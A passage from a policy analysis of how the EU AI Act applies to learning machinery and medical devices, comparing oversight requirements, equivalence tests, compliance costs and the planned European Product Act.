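Duties of quality management, monitoring and incident reporting do not fit easily into the delegated acts, which may amend only Annex III. That annex mostly sets requirements for the design and construction of machines, while these duties fall on a company and some begin only after sale. The Commission could require the maker to have a monitoring plan ready when the truck goes on the market, but it is less clear that a "health and safety requirement" can oblige the maker to carry out that plan five years later. The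 legislators did list Articles 72 and 73 in the mandate, which would help the Commission if a maker challenged the rules in court.

The mandate also leaves out the expertise of notified bodies. The European Union has introduced codes for the types of AI that a notified body can assess under the AI Act, including one for systems that "learn from their environment". A body that wants to assess such a system in a lift will eventually need to be designated for that code. The codes do not cover machinery, so machinery law would need another way to ensure that assessors understand learning systems.

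### When does a sector law protect equally well?

For products in Section A, the Commission must instead check whether the sector law already protects as well as the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts that specify which AI Act duties it limits. A limit must not reduce overall protection, even where the sector law protects equally well. The Commission cannot use this power to limit the duties to monitor products after sale and report incidents, or the deployer's duties.

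Parliament and Council have three months to object to these Commission acts, and either can extend this to six. Acts that the Commission adopts on the last permitted day could therefore take effect as late as February 2028, six months before the requirements start to apply. A maker that relied on an expected exemption would have little time to change its product if Parliament objected.

Comparing the texts, the simplest way to judge equivalence, works for technical documentation because two laws that require the same file overlap, but it can mislead for oversight. The device rules require makers to reduce use errors, which resembles the AI Act's provision on automation bias. But a maker could reduce use errors by enlarging a button without addressing radiologists' excessive trust in the scan reader.

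Another way is to compare the errors that remain after oversight. Leaving aside correct results that the overseer wrongly changes, a sector law with an error rate e′ and a catch rate c′ protects at least as well as the AI Act, with rates e and c, if

e′(1 − c′) ≤ e(1 − c).

In the earlier example, the scan reader made 200 errors and radiologists caught 70% of them, missing 60. Suppose a sector law had weaker oversight but stricter testing, and radiologists caught only 40% of errors. For them to miss no more than 60, the stricter testing would have to cut the software's errors by at least half, to 100 or fewer.

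It is unclear whether better testing may replace oversight in this way. The text refers to levels of protection, which suggests that a different safeguard can count. But the benchmark is the protection from "the requirement or obligation concerned", which could mean that only another form of oversight will do. The first reading makes sense where a person has no time to act, as with a surgical device mid-cut. For most products, though, the Commission has no measurements of how often errors are caught, which it would need to make the comparison.

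A more practical test would check, for each ability in Article 14(4), whether a notified body could reject a product under the sector law for lacking it. If a radiologist could not switch off the scan reader's marks, an assessor might object under the device rules on use errors, but the maker could dispute the objection. Article 14 gives the assessor a clearer basis, so the device rules are not yet equivalent for that ability. The Commission can limit a duty in part, so it could remove duplicate paperwork and leave Article 14 unchanged.

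### Six requirements compared

Legislators could also go beyond the AI Act's wording. The table compares six requirements that they could add to sector laws.

| Requirement | What it mainly prevents | Main cost | How to test compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning after sale in safety functions | Loss of a protection that the maker tested | No adaptation between updates | Compare the software with the approved version |
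| Learning only within assessed limits | Foreseen dangers from learned behaviour | More analysis before sale | Try to push the product past its limits |
| Human approval of each update | Release of a worse version | New trials for each version | Check the trial results and signature |
| Staffed supervisory station | Dangers that develop over minutes | Wages | Send a test alert and time the response |
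| Overseer training | Missed or mistaken interventions | Working time | Show the overseer recorded failures |
| Periodic re-assessment | Drift and changes at the site | Inspections and interruptions | Compare the product and site with the original file |

A ban on learning in safety functions is the easiest requirement to check, and aviation already takes a similar approach. But it would not cover the truck's route program or fix a detector that fails to recognise dark jackets. It could also make some products less safe, such as a powered exoskeleton that learns its wearer's gait to prevent falls. The machinery mandate is a doubtful basis for a general ban, because the AI Act expressly provides for high-risk systems that keep learning.

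Limits on learning probably offer more protection for the effort they require, as long as the product can change only a few settings. The scan reader's single threshold has two extremes to test. A product with k independent settings, each with a highest and a lowest value, has 2^k combinations of extremes, so ten settings give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. Testing every combination is enough only if the danger cannot be greatest at values between the extremes.

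The truck's maker can avoid much of this work by assessing each stretch of aisle separately. If the map has 60 stretches and each is safe at its permitted speed, the maker doesn't need to test every route. This approach fails if the danger depends on how many trucks use the same stretch, so the maker would also have to limit traffic. An inspector could test the limits by feeding the program false travel times that make a forbidden passage appear faster.

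The more often a product changes, the more human approval costs. At one minute per trial, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, or €2,000 at the Commission's assumed labour cost of €40 an hour. Over a year, four updates would cost €8,000, weekly updates €104,000 and nightly updates €730,000. For a fleet of 500 trucks, that is €16, €208 or €1,460 per truck. A strict rule would favour infrequent updates, which is mostly sensible but could delay an urgent repair. The law could let a maker release such a repair after a shorter test if the trucks drive more slowly until the maker has finished the full test.

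Staffing a supervisory station at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year and costs about €350,000 at the same rate. This works out to €8,760 per truck for a fleet of forty, but €87,600 per truck for a fleet of four. Requiring a truck to stop if nobody answers its alert within a set time would be cheaper. Such a rule is also easier to test than a supervisor's attention, though it gives the maker a reason to suppress valid alerts as well as reduce false ones.

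A day of training costs €320 per supervisor at that rate, plus the trainer's time. It is worthwhile if supervisors practise with realistic failures, and they need more training when an update changes how the truck fails. It is less reliable as an examination, because a supervisor who notices 16 of 20 recorded failures scores 80% with a 95% margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way.

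For periodic re-assessment, the interval matters. In the earlier example, a detector's miss rate rose by 2% a week from 1 in 1,000. It would exceed 1.5 in 1,000 after

ln 1.5 / ln 1.02 ≈ 20.5 weeks,

so an annual inspection would come too late. Detecting an increase of that size would also take nearly 80,000 trials of each version, far more than an inspector could run on site. Yearly visits are better suited to checking the lighting, clothing, aisle map and position of the packing tables. The maker would have to track the miss rate continuously, using data from the whole fleet.

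The Commission could use the AI Act's rules on risk and quality management to set limits on learning and procedures for approving updates. It has less scope to require staffed stations and training, because the mandate does not include the deployer's duties. Machinery law can require the truck to stop when nobody responds, but a duty to employ and train someone to respond would fit better in workplace safety law.

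### The revision of the general product framework

Some requirements would fit better in the general framework for product law than in each sector law. The planned European Product Act would revise that framework and add new rules on standards and market surveillance. In April, the Commission told the machinery expert group that it wanted to speed up the citation of standards and involve more small businesses in writing them. It also said that current rules fail to keep non-compliant products off the market and that the authorities are short of resources.

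Much of the public discussion has been about imports. *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (Euronews, 2026) reported in September on plans for stricter import rules. *Towards the EU Product Act*, a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for stronger rules on placing consumer products on the market and for better surveillance. Learning products could benefit from better-funded authorities, but none of these proposals covers oversight of what a product learns.

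The framework would be a natural place for a common definition of substantial modification and a common procedure for planned changes. A maker of both trucks and medical devices could then describe the limits on learning in the same way for both. But much of the framework is a template for sector laws, so legislators would still have to write the new definition or procedure into each of those laws.

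The Commission is also preparing a digital product passport, which holds product information that people can open with a QR code. For a learning product, the passport could list the software version, the assessed limits on learning and the date of the last review. A warehouse operator buying a used truck could check these before letting it drive among staff. Sector laws would have to require this information and specify who may see it, and someone would have to update the passport whenever the software changed.
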